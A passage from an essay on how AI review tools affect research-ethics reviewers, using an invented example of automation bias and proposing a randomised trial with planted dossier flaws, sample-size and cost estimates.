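The benefit can also disappear earlier, while the reviewer is reading. Suppose that a reviewer working alone finds 70 of 100 problems and a model finds 80. These invented figures show what the two might find together:

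| Reviewer | Accepted from the model's 80 | Found among the 20 the model missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | – | – | 70 |
| Careful, with the model | 80 | 14 | 94 |
| Hurried, with the model | 64 | 4 | 68 |

An office could not predict from a model's recall of 80% how well a reviewer would do with it. A careful reviewer accepts every correct warning and still finds 70% of the problems the model missed. A hurried reviewer has seen so many false alarms that they dismiss a fifth of the correct warnings, and they barely read the parts of the dossier that the model did not flag. The hurried reviewer does slightly worse with the model than alone, even though the model does better than the reviewer.

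### The missing trial

To find out how an AI tool affects a committee's reviews, someone has to give reviewers the same dossiers with and without it. Experiments of this kind are feasible. In scientific peer review, James Zou and collaborators ran a randomised test of AI assistance on roughly 20,000 reviews (Stanford University, 2026). A test in ethics review could be much smaller.

The dossiers should come from finished studies, so that no participant's safety depends on the result. Experts would first list the problems already in them. The testers would then add a flaw to most of the dossiers, such as a missing consent statement or a breach of the assent rule, and leave a few sound ones unchanged. Each reviewer would read some dossiers unaided and some with the tool's report, but never the same dossier twice. In a third condition, reviewers would write down their own findings before opening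 the report. If this step reduced over-reliance on the tool, an office could adopt it immediately.

Markers who didn't know which condition each review came from would count the problems each reviewer missed and the false alarms that ended up in the letter to the applicant. The testers would also record the total time, including time spent checking the tool's comments. Seah argues that a delay is justified if the AI has identified a real concern that the committee used to overlook. The count of false alarms would help distinguish such delays from wasted time.

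To measure how often reviewers accept wrong advice, testers must include some dossiers in which the tool's report is wrong, preferably with errors the tool made in earlier runs. Suppose unaided reviewers miss the breach of the assent rule in 30% of readings, and those given a report that wrongly calls the plan compliant miss it in 55%. The wrong advice then accounts for only 25 of those 55 percentage points, because reviewers would have missed the breach in 30% of readings anyway. If testers include more wrong reports than the tool normally produces, they must adjust the overall results to its normal error rate. Too many errors would also make reviewers unusually suspicious.

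A study would need about 290 readings per condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in the share of planted flaws found. A hundred reviewers would supply 300 per condition if each read nine flawed dossiers, three in each condition. The study should need somewhat more than 290, because readings by the same person or of the same dossier are not independent. Assuming two hours per reading and $100 an hour, the 900 readings would cost $180,000. For comparison, Hosseini and colleagues were told that one leading American centre spent around $4.5 million on its ethics board in 2024.

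This design tests single reviewers, who decide many expedited cases. To test full-committee review, the testers would have to randomise whole committees, which is much more expensive. They couldn't extrapolate from individuals, because discussion might correct one member's misplaced trust in the tool or spread it to the others.
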